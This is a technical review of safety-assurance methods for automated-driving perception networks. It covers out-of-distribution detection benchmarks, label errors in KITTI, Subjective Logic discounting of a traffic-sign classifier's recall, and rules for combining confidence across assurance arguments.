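The three remaining ratings all concern *out-of-distribution detection*, a safeguard that flags inputs unlike the training data. A network's output is less trustworthy on such inputs, and flagging them allows the car to respond cautiously.

To define unfamiliar inputs, the team first has to define familiar ones, and this brings back the doubts about G2.1. Burton and Herd simply refer to that rating and add that the network is hard to interpret. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, separate several cases that the entry treats as one. They use the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads:

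- A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain.
- A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training data contain too few images of it.
- The network may also have failed to learn a sign because of the settings that the engineers chose for training.

Each case has a different remedy. The operator can keep the car out of China, and the team can collect more images of the rare sign. The team can find signs that the network failed to learn by testing it on existing images, so the uncertainty in that case can be less severe than for G2.1.

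Researchers have also had trouble separating familiar from unfamiliar objects. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) examined the standard benchmark for out-of-distribution object detection. Its designers assumed that the images in its "unknown" sets contained none of the classes the detectors had trained on, so they counted every detection in those images as a mistake. Montoya and colleagues found two known classes in the images: people, and dining tables whose cutlery, glasses and food were labelled but not the tables themselves. A detector that correctly found a person in one of these images was therefore marked wrong. Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images, partly by hand. This is feasible for a fixed list of classes and a few thousand photographs, but not for everything a car might meet, so the rating for context would not change.

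### How well detectors find unfamiliar objects

The evidence rating concerns how well the safeguard works. Many methods score only the boxes a detector has already drawn, so if the detector draws no box around a fallen tree, the car receives no warning.

Montoya and colleagues found that the standard benchmark hid this problem. One detector trained on driving images produced no detections in 59% of the images in one unknown set, and the usual scores ignored those images. They therefore built a new test that uses the labelled positions of the unknown objects, and tried four detectors with a range of scoring methods. On average, the methods identified about 14% of the unknown objects most like the training classes. For those least like them, the figure was 3% to 9%, depending on the type of method. The images come from general photo collections, so these are not rates for traffic. But the results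 show that the older scores are poor evidence for G4.3, because a method could do well on them while missing most unknown objects.

Artificial training examples can improve on this considerably. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add about 15,600 unusual objects, of 90 kinds, to street scenes. A second model checked each added object and corrected its bounding box. They trained a detector with one extra class for anything unusual and tested it on real photographs.

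The table compares it with an ordinary detector and with VOS. The ordinary detector gets credit for any box on an unknown object, whatever the label. VOS is an earlier method that simulates unfamiliar objects inside the network instead of in the image.

| Test set | Unknown objects | Found by ordinary detector | Found by VOS | Found after synthetic training | False detections after synthetic training |
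|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 25.5% | 2.9% | 85.2% | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 60.9% | 39.8% | 57.3% | 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 28.7% | 17.3% | 64.6% | 2,565 |

RoadObstacle shows small objects on the road from a driver's viewpoint, much like the painted training scenes. If the objects are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the new detector is about 82% to 88%, so the uncertainty at level 2 is mild. RoadAnomaly consists of pictures from the web, some with dense groups such as a flock of sheep. The new detector found slightly fewer objects there than the ordinary one, though the ordinary one made 6,772 false detections.

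The 28-point difference between these test sets is far larger than the sampling error in either. No one can say which set better resembles the unfamiliar objects that a particular car will meet. The missing severity for this entry should therefore be "severe" at level 3, and the new results would not change it. They are still a good reason to change the design, because the additional class lowered average precision for pedestrians by only 0.9 points, from 42.3 to 41.4 on a scale of 0 to 100.

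The evidence at level 4 is also somewhat encouraging, because the gain does not seem to depend on guessing which objects will appear. Of the 90 kinds of object painted into the training images, 20 also occurred in the test sets. When Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 from the training images, the average precision of one of their detectors on LostAndFound fell from 29.2 to 25.6. Removing 20 kinds that did not occur in the tests lowered it to 25.1, so the variety of training objects seems to matter more than whether they match the test objects. The tests are still limited to objects that somebody thought to photograph.

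The "detect all obstacles" remedy has to account for false detections. At the settings in the table, the detector made about one false detection for every correct one on RoadObstacle and two for every correct one on LostAndFound. A car could not brake for all of them, so the team would need either a second sensor to confirm detections or a stricter threshold, at which the detector would miss more real objects.

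### Whether unfamiliar objects cause the failures

The rating for inference concerns whether this safeguard matters much for safety. Burton and Herd are severely uncertain about this because the team does not understand the true causes of the detector's errors. Suppose the safeguard prevents 85% of the failures caused by unfamiliar objects. If such objects cause half of all failures, it prevents more than 40% of the total, but if they cause one failure in 20, it prevents only about 4%.

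None of the benchmarks can settle this, because researchers chose the images for their unusual objects, and so the images can't show how often such objects appear on ordinary journeys. The entry gives no level, but it seems to involve two. The frequency of unfamiliar objects is missing evidence, at level 3, and the team could estimate it from recorded driving. The causes of the detector's errors belong at level 4. Targeted experiments can help identify them, for instance by adding an unfamiliar object to a scene the detector normally handles well and checking whether the detector then misses a pedestrian.

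### A further rating: the data

Burton and Herd's table has no entry for the data branch, although both claims in that branch are open to doubt. A large and varied dataset may be weaker evidence of representativeness (G3.1) than it appears. Ilyas and colleagues added street images from Cityscapes to their training data and tested three detectors on LostAndFound, which was recorded in the same country and with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. Average precision rose by 3.3 and 4.3 points for two of the detectors and fell by 1.3 for the third. Adding images from BDD100K, which match neither the country nor the camera, brought only about one more point. A team should therefore hesitate to rely on even a large dataset from elsewhere.

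There is more direct evidence about label accuracy (G3.2). The rating below is an exercise in Burton and Herd's style, not part of their work. It concerns an imaginary team that trains and tests a pedestrian detector on KITTI's original labels and claims they are accurate.

An unlabelled pedestrian distorts a test whether or not the detector finds the person. The test counts a correct detection as a false alarm and does not count a miss. A detector that misses the same pedestrians as the annotators therefore looks better than it is.

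Penquitt and colleagues rechecked 1,497 KITTI images, which had 896 pedestrian labels. They counted only pedestrians who were at least 25 pixels tall, had a probability of at least 80%, and stood outside the regions deliberately left unlabelled in KITTI. Of these, 97 had no label and 109 had badly fitting boxes. They divide these 206 errors by the sum of the errors and the original labels, which gives about 19%. Without the conditions, the figure is 49%. They describe 18% as a minimum, but their counts give about 13% for people at least 40 pixels tall, who are usually closer to the car.

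| Level | What the doubt concerns | Before the recheck | After the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annotators give different answers | Severe | Mild, because many people judged each object |
| 2 | The size of the sample | Severe | Mild, with an interval of about 16% to 21% under the strict conditions |
| 3 | Whether the evidence covers the relevant errors | Severe | Mild for this dataset, once the team fixes a definition |
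| 4 | What counts as a pedestrian | Severe | Severe |

New results change the rating here, unlike in the out-of-distribution entries. The uncertainty is now mild at three levels, but the claim has become much harder to defend because the team has good evidence that the labels are inaccurate. A manager who looked only at the ratings would see an improvement, so any such rating should also state whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim.

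The effect on test results can be large. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four well-known datasets, including KITTI and Cityscapes, and tested existing detectors against the old and new labels. The average precision of YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on the original labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7 points on KITTI but rose from 38.1 to 44.4 on Cityscapes. Much of the fall on KITTI is probably due to different labelling rules, since the new labels include objects in regions that KITTI deliberately left out. Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable, but on KITTI the general-purpose detector Grounding DINO moved from fourth to first, so a team choosing a detector by its KITTI score could have made a different choice.

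If a team corrects the labels, the corrected ones need rating too. In the 2025 recheck, Penquitt and colleagues estimated from 200 images that their new labels missed only about 0.5% of pedestrians. With roughly one pedestrian per image, that is about one missed pedestrian, so the true rate could easily be 2% or 3%. In the 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues estimated that the new KITTI labels still missed 11.6% of all visible objects, down from 41.5%. This figure covers seven classes and comes from a different labelling procedure, so it does not contradict the earlier one. A team that needs accurate pedestrian labels should probably check either set itself before relying on it.

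Automatic tools find only some of the label errors. In the 2025 study, they missed up to 66% of them. In the 2026 study, sorting a detector's unmatched detections by confidence worked better than three purpose-built methods, and on KITTI it found 62% of the errors. All of these tools rely on a detector to propose where an object might be, so they tend to overlook pedestrians that both the annotators and the detector have missed. The car is also most likely to miss these pedestrians on the road. To find them, the team needs people to search a random sample of whole images without seeing the detector's output.

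## A traffic-sign classifier whose 98% recall is discounted

When the recheck exposed labelling errors in KITTI, the imaginary team's uncertainty fell from severe to mild, but its claim became much harder to defend. A single severity scale cannot record both changes. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton use a notation that records them separately, with numbers instead of words.

They try it on a neural network that recognises traffic signs for a motorway driving function. The function has to hand control back to the driver at roadworks, so missing a construction sign could be dangerous. In their test, the network recognises 98% of these signs, a measure called *recall*. They ask how far a safety team should trust that figure.

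### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A *subjective opinion* about a claim consists of three numbers that add up to one: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. The idea comes from Subjective Logic, a system for reasoning with uncertain beliefs that the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed. If a team has *r* observations that support the claim and *s* that count against it, then:

> *b* = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)  *d* = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)  *u* = *W* ÷ ...

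The prior weight, *W*, sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. It is usually 2 for a claim that is either true or false. Six observations for a claim and two against then give the opinion (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). With 600 for and 200 against, the balance of evidence is the same, but the opinion is about (0.748, 0.249, 0.003), which leaves hardly any uncertainty. Unlike Burton and Herd's earlier measure, 1 − *p*, an opinion shows missing evidence as uncertainty and contrary evidence as disbelief.

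A fourth number, the *base rate* *a*, is the probability the team would assign without any evidence, normally 0.5. The expected probability is *b* + *a* × *u*, which gives 0.7 for the opinion (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

Each opinion also corresponds to a *Beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible every possible success rate between 0 and 1 is. Two parameters determine its shape:

> α = *r* + *aW*
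>
> β = *s* + (1 − *a*)*W*

With the usual values these are *r* + 1 and *s* + 1, as if the team had seen one extra success and one extra failure. The expected probability is then (*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2). In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) identify this as Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for estimating a probability from a few trials. The curve narrows as evidence accumulates, and the range that holds its middle 95% is the 95% *credible interval*. So far, the method is ordinary Bayesian statistics in a different notation.

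### How doubt about one result weakens another

The notation becomes more useful when one piece of evidence bears on how far to trust another. Suppose a mechanic thinks that a car's brakes are sound, and the car's owner has an opinion about whether the mechanic is reliable. *Trust discounting* combines the two. If *t* is the owner's belief that the mechanic is reliable, then:

> new belief = *t* × mechanic's belief
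>
> new disbelief = *t* × mechanic's disbelief
>
> new uncertainty = 1 − new belief − new disbelief

If the mechanic's opinion is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and *t* is 0.5, the owner's opinion becomes (0.4, 0.05, 0.55). The lost belief turns into uncertainty because an unreliable mechanic's approval is no reason to think the brakes are bad.

Herd and Burton treat the recall measurement like the mechanic's opinion. They treat secondary evidence, such as how well the test images cover the operating conditions, like the owner's view of the mechanic. Subjective Logic has several discounting rules, and they chose this one because the others depend on features of trust between people or on base rates, which they consider irrelevant here.

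Only *t* enters the formulas, so the rule gives the same result whether the rest of the owner's opinion is disbelief or uncertainty, a difference that matters for safety. A team with good evidence that a fifth of its labels are wrong might hold the opinion (0.8, 0.2, 0) about them. A team that has barely checked its labels might hold (0.8, 0, 0.2). Both would discount their recall by the same amount, although the first team knows it has a problem to fix.

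### From 98% to 94%

Herd and Burton trained a ResNet-18, a common image-classification network with 18 layers, on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains more than 50,000 images of signs in 43 classes. The test set has 12,629 images, of which 480 show construction signs. The network recognised 470 of these.

With *r* = 470 and *s* = 10, the opinion about recall is (0.975, 0.021, 0.004). Herd and Burton give its 95% interval as 0.956 to 0.991 and suggest that a cautious team assume 95.6% instead of 98%. This first reduction reflects only the number of images.

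They then measure calibration with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome. For an image that shows a construction sign, a stated probability of 0.9 contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, while 0.3 contributes 0.49. The squared errors for the 480 construction signs add up to 2.148, so the Brier score is about 0.004, which is very good.

To turn the score into an opinion, Herd and Burton divide the sum of squared errors by the number of images plus *W* to get the disbelief, and divide *W* by the same total to get the uncertainty. The remainder is the belief. They report belief, disbelief and uncertainty as (0.995, 0.004, 0.0002). Discounting recall by this opinion gives (0.971, 0.021, 0.01) and widens the reported interval to 0.94–0.994.

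The last step accounts for coverage, which a team can measure by listing the relevant conditions, such as time of day, rain and the state of the road, and calculating what share of their combinations appears in the dataset. Herd and Burton recalculated the interval for a range of assumed coverage values instead of measuring coverage. The interval's lower end stays at 0.94 for coverage of 99.9% or more, but falls to 0.91 at 99% and 0.70 at 90%. They conclude that a safety team should assume a recall of at most 94%.

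### Recomputing the steps

The printed uncertainty of the calibration opinion, 0.0002, does not follow from the paper's formula. With 480 images, the formula gives 2 ÷ 482, or about 0.004, which is about 20 times as large. The calibration opinion is then (0.991, 0.004, 0.004), and the discounted opinion about recall is (0.967, 0.021, 0.013).

The intervals are also too wide for their 95% label. The middle 95% of the first Beta distribution runs from 0.962 to 0.989, but the printed limits of 0.956 and 0.991 enclose 99% of it. Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, an account of the same experiment by Herd's institute, gives lower bounds of 96% and then about 95%. True 95% intervals would give those bounds if the calibration uncertainty were left uncorrected.

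The next table corrects both errors. The coverage rows assume that the team knows the coverage exactly.

| Evidence included | Corrected opinion | Equivalent number of images | Published lower bound | Corrected 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only | (0.975, 0.021, 0.004) | 480 | 0.956 | 0.962 |
| Recall and calibration | (0.967, 0.021, 0.013) | 155 | 0.94 | 0.943 |
| The same, with 99% coverage | (0.957, 0.020, 0.023) | 87 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
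| The same, with 90% coverage | (0.870, 0.019, 0.111) | 16 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The headline figure of 94% still holds because the errors nearly cancel, since leaving out the uncertainty raised the lower bound and using the wider interval reduced it. A team that actually wanted 99% intervals would have to assume about 93% after the calibration step. For 90% coverage, the correction is larger, from 0.70 to 0.77.

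The column of equivalent images, calculated by working backwards from *u*, gives the number of undiscounted test images that would leave the same uncertainty. After the calibration step, the team is as uncertain as if it had tested on 155 images and discarded the other 325. At 90% coverage, the equivalent is only 16 images. More images of the same kind would barely help, because the uncertainty can never fall below 0.1, which corresponds to 18 images. It is right to raise the uncertainty, since dry-weather images cannot show how the network performs in rain. But the limit of 18 images depends on setting *W* to 2. Setting *W* to 10 would raise the limit to 90 images without any change to the network or the signs.

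### Weak points in the evidence

Herd and Burton divide uncertainty into three layers: the model, the data and the input space. These match the system, observations and environment in Burton and Herd's scheme. Herd and Burton place calibration in the model layer. The number of images concerns the relation between the model and the data, and coverage concerns the relation between the data and the input space.

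The calibration step is the least convincing. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can cause misclassifications and so distort the counts behind the recall figure. But a classifier normally picks the class with the highest probability, and comparing that class with the label shows whether it missed the sign. Rescaling the probabilities can improve the calibration without changing any of the classifier's answers. The ten missed signs also contribute to the Brier score, so the method penalises the network for them twice.

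A Brier score for construction signs alone is also weak evidence of calibration. A network that labelled every image in the test set a construction sign, with a probability of 100%, would get a perfect score. The published sum of squared errors, 2.148 for all 480 images, also looks too low. For each of the ten missed signs, some other class must have had a higher probability, so the probability of "construction sign" was at most 0.5 and the squared error at least 0.25. The misses alone should therefore contribute at least 2.5. Herd and Burton may have calculated the score differently from their formula. The discrepancy would have little effect on the final interval.

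A more serious doubt is whether the test images are independent. The benchmark contains 30 images of each physical sign, taken from a passing car, so the 480 test images probably show only 16 signs. If results for the same sign had a correlation of 0.5, the images would provide about as much information as 31 independent ones, and the lower bound for recall would be about 0.86 before any discounting. The correlation is invented, but a team could estimate it from the test results by checking whether the ten misses all belong to one or two signs. To represent the problem in Subjective Logic, the team only has to enter smaller values of *r* and *s*.

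These 16 signs also limit coverage. Herd and Burton's example of an operational design domain has seven features, including four times of day and five road conditions. There are 960 ways to combine all seven. Testing every pair of values from different features is less demanding, since there are only 167 pairs. If conditions stay the same while a car passes a sign, 16 signs can show at most 16 of the 20 pairs of time and road condition. The construction-sign test can therefore cover at most about 98% of all pairs, and less than 2% of full combinations. Some combinations may never occur, but the choice between counting pairs and counting full combinations still affects the result far more than the calibration does.

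None of the steps checks whether the list of features is complete. If nobody has thought of dirt on the signs, a dataset can reach 100% coverage without containing a single dirty sign. In Dow's levels, the number of images belongs to level 2 and coverage to level 3, so the calculation leaves out level 4.

### What the discounted number means

The figure of 0.943 is a lower bound on recall, and nobody has observed the network missing 5.7% of construction signs. The bound doesn't cover conditions missing from the test, where recall could be lower.

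Suppose coverage is 90% and the missing conditions account for 10% of the construction signs that the car encounters. Even if the network missed every one of those signs, its overall recall would be about 0.9 × 97.9% = 88%, so the discounted lower bound of 0.77 is too pessimistic. But coverage counts every combination of conditions equally, however common it is. If the missing 10% of combinations accounted for 30% of encounters, recall could fall to 69%, and the same bound could be too optimistic. A team that knows how often the missing conditions occur would do better to calculate the worst case directly.

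The discounted opinion is more useful for showing how well the evidence supports the recall figure. It can help a team decide what to do next, because at 90% coverage, collecting images in conditions the test set lacks reduces the uncertainty far more than running a larger test in conditions it already covers. Herd and Burton describe the result as a measure of "subjective trust" and call for empirical work on how well it captures actual statistical uncertainty.

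They also point out that trust discounting can only increase uncertainty. Other evidence, such as a robustness test that supports an accuracy figure, might reduce it, and Subjective Logic has fusion rules for combining such evidence. They leave combining evidence this way to later work, along with handling evidence that is hard to express as a ratio, such as explanations of how a network reaches its answers.

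### Safety contracts as opinions

Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, apply the notation to safety contracts, which require a system to meet its guarantees whenever its assumptions hold. Their example is the same kind of traffic-sign classifier. The guarantee is that it does not miss construction signs, and the assumptions are that the camera works properly and that noise and weather stay within the specification.

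The argument needs opinions about three claims. The first is that the assumptions hold. The second, the *sufficiency claim*, is that the classifier meets the guarantee when they hold. The third, the *resilience claim*, is that the system stays safe when they don't, because it detects the violation and switches the function off. The resilience claim fills a gap in the original contract, which requires nothing when its assumptions fail. The team can also use this claim to record its doubts about unknown triggering conditions.

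| Claim | Opinion | Expected probability | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | (0.874, 0.051, 0.075) | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Sufficiency | (0.977, 0.020, 0.004) | 0.98 | 0.964 |
| Resilience | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| The function meets its safety requirements | (0.890, 0.018, 0.092) | 0.98 | 0.896 |

The sufficiency opinion comes from a test in which the classifier found 500 signs and missed 10. Herd and colleagues had no measurements for the assumptions, so they started from the judgement "very likely true with high confidence" and looked up the corresponding opinion on a standard scale. This lets the calculation use qualitative ratings, but the opinion's three decimal places still come from a verbal judgement. The resilience opinion is completely uncertain because the example supposes that the team knows of no protective measures yet.

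Conditional deduction combines these into the last row. It is the Subjective Logic counterpart of averaging over the cases where the assumptions hold and those where they fail. The new doubts about the assumptions reduce the lower bound from 0.964 to 0.896, but the expected probability stays at 0.98 despite them.

This is odd in terms of ordinary probabilities. The assumptions have an expected probability of 0.911, and the classifier succeeds in about 97.9% of cases when they hold. Its overall success rate would be between about 89%, if it always failed when the assumptions did not hold, and about 98%, if it never failed in those cases. The published expectation is at the top of this range, although the team knows nothing about resilience.

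The reason is the base rate. The deduction rule calculates a new base rate from the opinions it combines. Since the resilience opinion contains no belief or disbelief, the new base rate comes almost entirely from the sufficiency opinion and is also about 0.98. With the usual base rate of 0.5, the expected probability would be about 0.94 and the lower bound about 0.80. A manager who saw only the 98% could conclude that the missing protective measures hardly matter, so anyone who reports such an expectation should state the base rate with it.

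### Whether the recall is high enough

A trustworthy recall figure is of little use unless the team knows what recall the function needs. Herd and Burton remark that 98% is "certainly not sufficient" for this function, but they set no target. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) observe in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* that it is often unclear how metrics relate to safety requirements and how to choose suitable target values. Their method uses subjective opinions to relate the properties of a learned function to the evidence for them, and combines these opinions to express confidence that the function meets a requirement.

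If the traffic-sign classifier needs a recall of at least 95%, a team can use the Beta distribution to calculate the probability that it meets this target. On the test result alone, the probability is about 99.9%. Calibration reduces it to about 94.5%, coverage of 99% reduces it to 85%, and coverage of 90% reduces it to 43%. These percentages are probably easier to use for a decision than the lower bounds, because they give the probability that the network is good enough. They still depend on the same discounts, so the 43% is no better founded than the lower bound of 0.77.

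### Later tests of the method

Researchers can check whether such numbers are trustworthy only where they know the true answer. According to *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018), a simulation can measure how closely Subjective Logic's expected probabilities match the true ones, and whether its stated uncertainty reflects the typical distance between the two. The second measurement matters more for trust discounting, which changes the uncertainty much more than the expected value.

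Herd and colleagues ran such a simulation in their work on CUBICS, the method that keeps separate records for different driving conditions. They combined rain, wind and time of day into eight situations and gave an imaginary perception function a fixed failure rate in each. They started from almost complete uncertainty and updated their opinions over 5,000 simulated cycles. The estimates approached the true rates in all eight, but the curves stayed wider for the rare situations.

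This confirms that opinions built from counts behave as they should when the assumptions hold. The result was expected, because the program knew which situation applied in each cycle, so the method reduced to standard Bayesian counting. The simulation did not use trust discounting.

Their test set of real driving images contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The measured recall is therefore 0%, but the corresponding opinion shows how little data supports that figure. Its uncertainty is 0.67 and its expected recall is 0.33, so an engineer should collect more images before drawing a conclusion. When data is scarce, the base rate also matters. For the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the expected recall from 0.22 to 0.28.

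Other follow-up work extends the notation without testing the discounts. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025) use the notation to calculate how *defeaters* (specific reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence) affect the rest of an argument. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add uncertainty to a recall figure because they know too little about the dataset's quality, but they choose the amount by judgement.

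Researchers could test trust discounting with a dataset that records the weather and time of day. They would remove all the images for some conditions, calculate the discounted interval from the rest, and then measure recall on the complete set. If they repeated this for many networks and combinations of missing conditions, about 95% of the intervals should contain the measured recall. If far fewer did, the discounts would be too small. If almost all did, a team using the discounts might reject classifiers that are good enough.

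## Combining confidence across a whole argument

The discounted recall of 94% applies to one test of one network. The decision to put a car on the road depends on dozens of claims, and requires working out how doubts about each one affect the top-level claim. Burton and Herd's levels and severities don't include a rule for combining these doubts.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for combining subjective opinions, which are triples of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. Every goal, assumption and piece of evidence is given an opinion, and the calculation runs upwards from the evidence to the top goal.

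### Doubt about the links

The step from a premise to a conclusion can be wrong even if the premise is true. Herd and colleagues therefore attach two opinions to each arrow in the diagram, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one about the conclusion if the premise is false. This pair is the arrow's *warrant*, which the team has to justify, for instance at an assurance claim point.

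They then use conditional deduction to average over the two cases. In ordinary probabilities, the rule would be:

> Pr(conclusion) = Pr(premise) × Pr(conclusion if the premise is true) + (1 − Pr(premise)) × Pr(conclusion if the premise is false)

In the example, every link has the opinion (0.95, 0, 0.05) for a true premise and (0, 1, 0) for a false one, where the three numbers are belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Deduction then multiplies the premise's belief by 0.95, leaves its disbelief unchanged and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. Evidence of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) therefore gives a conclusion of (0.76, 0.10, 0.14).

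The setting for a false premise treats the conclusion as false whenever its premise is false. Herd and colleagues choose it to be conservative, but it does not suit every link. If a proof that a program is correct contains a mistake, the program may still be correct. The team has lost a reason to believe the program is correct, but the mistake is not evidence that the program is wrong.

### Three ways to combine sub-claims

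When several sub-claims support one goal, the team has to decide how to combine them before applying the warrant. Herd and colleagues use three main operations. The table applies each to the opinions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), both with a base rate of 0.5.

| Relation between the sub-claims | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The goal needs both | Multiplication | (0.53, 0.37, 0.10) |
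| Either is enough for the goal | Co-multiplication | (0.92, 0.04, 0.04) |
| Both are independent support for the same claim | Cumulative fusion | (0.74, 0.21, 0.05) |

Belief ranges from 0.53 to 0.92, although the evidence is the same in each row. The usual diagrams do not show which relation the author intended, so two assessors could read the same diagram differently and arrive at very different levels of belief.

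Fusion is the easiest to check because it amounts to adding observations. With the usual prior weight of 2, the first opinion corresponds to 16 observations for the claim and 2 against, and the second to 12 for and 6 against. The totals are 28 for and 8 against, which gives the opinion in the table.

### From the evidence to the top goal

The example has seven goals, G1 to G7, and three pieces of evidence. The top goal, G1, needs both G2 and G3. G2 is the claim that the design mitigates the first hazard, and G4 and G5 should each support it independently. G3 holds if either of two safeguards works, and G6 and G7 each cover one of them.

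Herd and colleagues run the calculation first with perfect evidence, with the opinion (1, 0, 0) for each piece of evidence, and then with partial evidence. The partial opinions are (0.9, 0, 0.1) for the evidence under G4, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) under G6 and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) under G7. G5 has no evidence in either case.

| Goal | What supports it | With perfect evidence | With partial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
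| G4 | Evidence | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.86, 0, 0.14) |
| G5 | Nothing | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| G6 | Evidence | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) |
| G7 | Evidence | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) |
| G2 | G4 and G5, fused | (0.91, 0, 0.09) | (0.82, 0, 0.18) |
| G3 | G6 or G7 | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) |
| G1 | G2 and G3 | (0.86, 0, 0.14) | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) |

Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top goal is only 0.86. The shortfall comes entirely from the links. Three links, each with a belief of 0.95, connect the evidence for G4 to the top goal, and 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.86. With ten such links, belief would fall to about 0.60.

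More testing cannot recover this loss. If the team kept its partial evidence but made every link perfect, belief in the top goal would rise from 0.74 to about 0.87, slightly more than it would with perfect evidence and the same links. The figure of 0.95 is only an illustration, so the example doesn't show how weak the links in real arguments are. But it suggests that a team should spend some effort justifying its inferences, especially in a deep argument. To keep belief at 0.99 after three links, each link would need a value of about 0.997.

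The top-line figure also does not show two things that a reviewer would want to know. Half of the planned support for G2 is missing because G5 has no support, but this does not affect the figure because fusing an empty opinion with G4 changes nothing. The evidence for G7 has high disbelief (0.3), almost all of which disappears at G3 because G6 is an alternative. That is reasonable if the safeguards are independent.

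The published figures for G1 were also calculated as if an assumption attached to it were certainly true. If the team's opinion about that assumption were instead (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the top goal would fail without it, belief in the top goal would be only about 0.44 with the partial evidence.

### Bayesian networks and belief functions

Two older families of methods address the same problem. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show what depends on what. Analysts enter a table of probabilities for each quantity, and software calculates how a finding about one changes the probabilities of the others.

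*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example about software testing. Engineers derive both the program and the test oracle (the means of deciding whether a test result is right) from one specification, so a mistake in the specification can make both wrong. In the paper's model, a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one 33% of the time. If the team waits to start testing until it is confident that the specification is testable, an incorrect program passes only 13% of the time.

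The inputs printed in their report give about 14% and 8%, not the published results. Those results follow if a bad oracle passes an incorrect program 86% of the time instead of the stated 30%. Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked" their probabilities "from the air", so the discrepancy has no practical consequence, but it shows how much one wrong table entry can change the results.

A network is useful because it can represent shared causes, such as the faulty specification. An ordinary safety argument does not show these dependencies, so a program cannot generate a good network from the argument alone. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend networks only for steps where the sub-claims depend on each other in complicated ways.

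*Dempster–Shafer theory* lets people assign belief to sets of possibilities. Suppose a camera's output for a traffic light justifies a weight of 0.5 for green, 0.2 for "yellow or green", 0.1 for red and 0.2 for "any colour". The belief in green is 0.5, and its *plausibility* is 0.9 because only the 0.1 on red counts against it. For a claim that is either true or false, a subjective opinion contains the same information, since belief is *b* and plausibility is *b* + *u*.

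Dempster's rule for combining two sources discards the weight on which they conflict and scales up the rest. If one source gives 0.7 for a claim and 0.1 against, and another gives 0.5 for and 0.2 against, the combined belief in the claim is about 0.81. The result does not show that a conflict of 0.19 was discarded. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby take the number of alternatives as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory.

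### Counting eliminated doubts

In *Baconian* methods, named after Francis Bacon, a team lists the reasons why a claim in the safety argument might be false and counts how many it has eliminated, instead of assigning the claim a fractional degree of belief. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed the idea behind these methods in the 1970s.

For the camera model that reads traffic lights, the list of doubts might include sampling error, repeated pictures of the same lights, wrong labels, rain and flicker. If the team has dealt with the first three, its score is 3 out of 5. This doesn't mean the claim has a 60% chance of being true, because the doubts are not equally serious and rain alone could make the claim false. If somebody thinks of a sixth doubt, the score drops to 3 out of 6 even though the model is no worse. Scores for different claims are not comparable either, because a careful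 team will usually find more doubts than a careless one.

The score is useful because it comes with a list of the doubts that remain. It does not show whether those doubts are tolerable, and it cannot include doubts that nobody has thought of.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby want teams to settle whether an argument is sound before they calculate anything. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), requires every reasoning step to be deductive, meaning that the sub-claims, if true, guarantee the conclusion. An explicit *side claim* states the conditions under which the step works. A step often relies on a *theory*, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines as a template that can be reused in many arguments.

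One of their examples concerns unreachable code, which is dangerous in an aircraft because a fault might activate it. The evidence shows that the tests reached a specified coverage, and a theory of testing connects this measurement to the useful claim that the software contains no unreachable code. The side claim might be that the engineers measured coverage on the program the computer runs, not on its source code.

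To judge whether evidence tells them anything, assessors use a *confirmation measure* such as this one:

> log( Pr(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ Pr(evidence if the claim is false) )

In the corrected testing example, a correct program is about seven times as likely to pass as an incorrect one. Evidence that is equally likely whether the program is correct or incorrect has a ratio of one and a measure of zero, even if it looks impressive.

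The team also searches for defeaters (reasons for doubt) and records how it dealt with each. The aim is an *indefeasible* case, meaning that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision" (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 2025). Small doubts are acceptable if the team can show that their combined risk is negligible.

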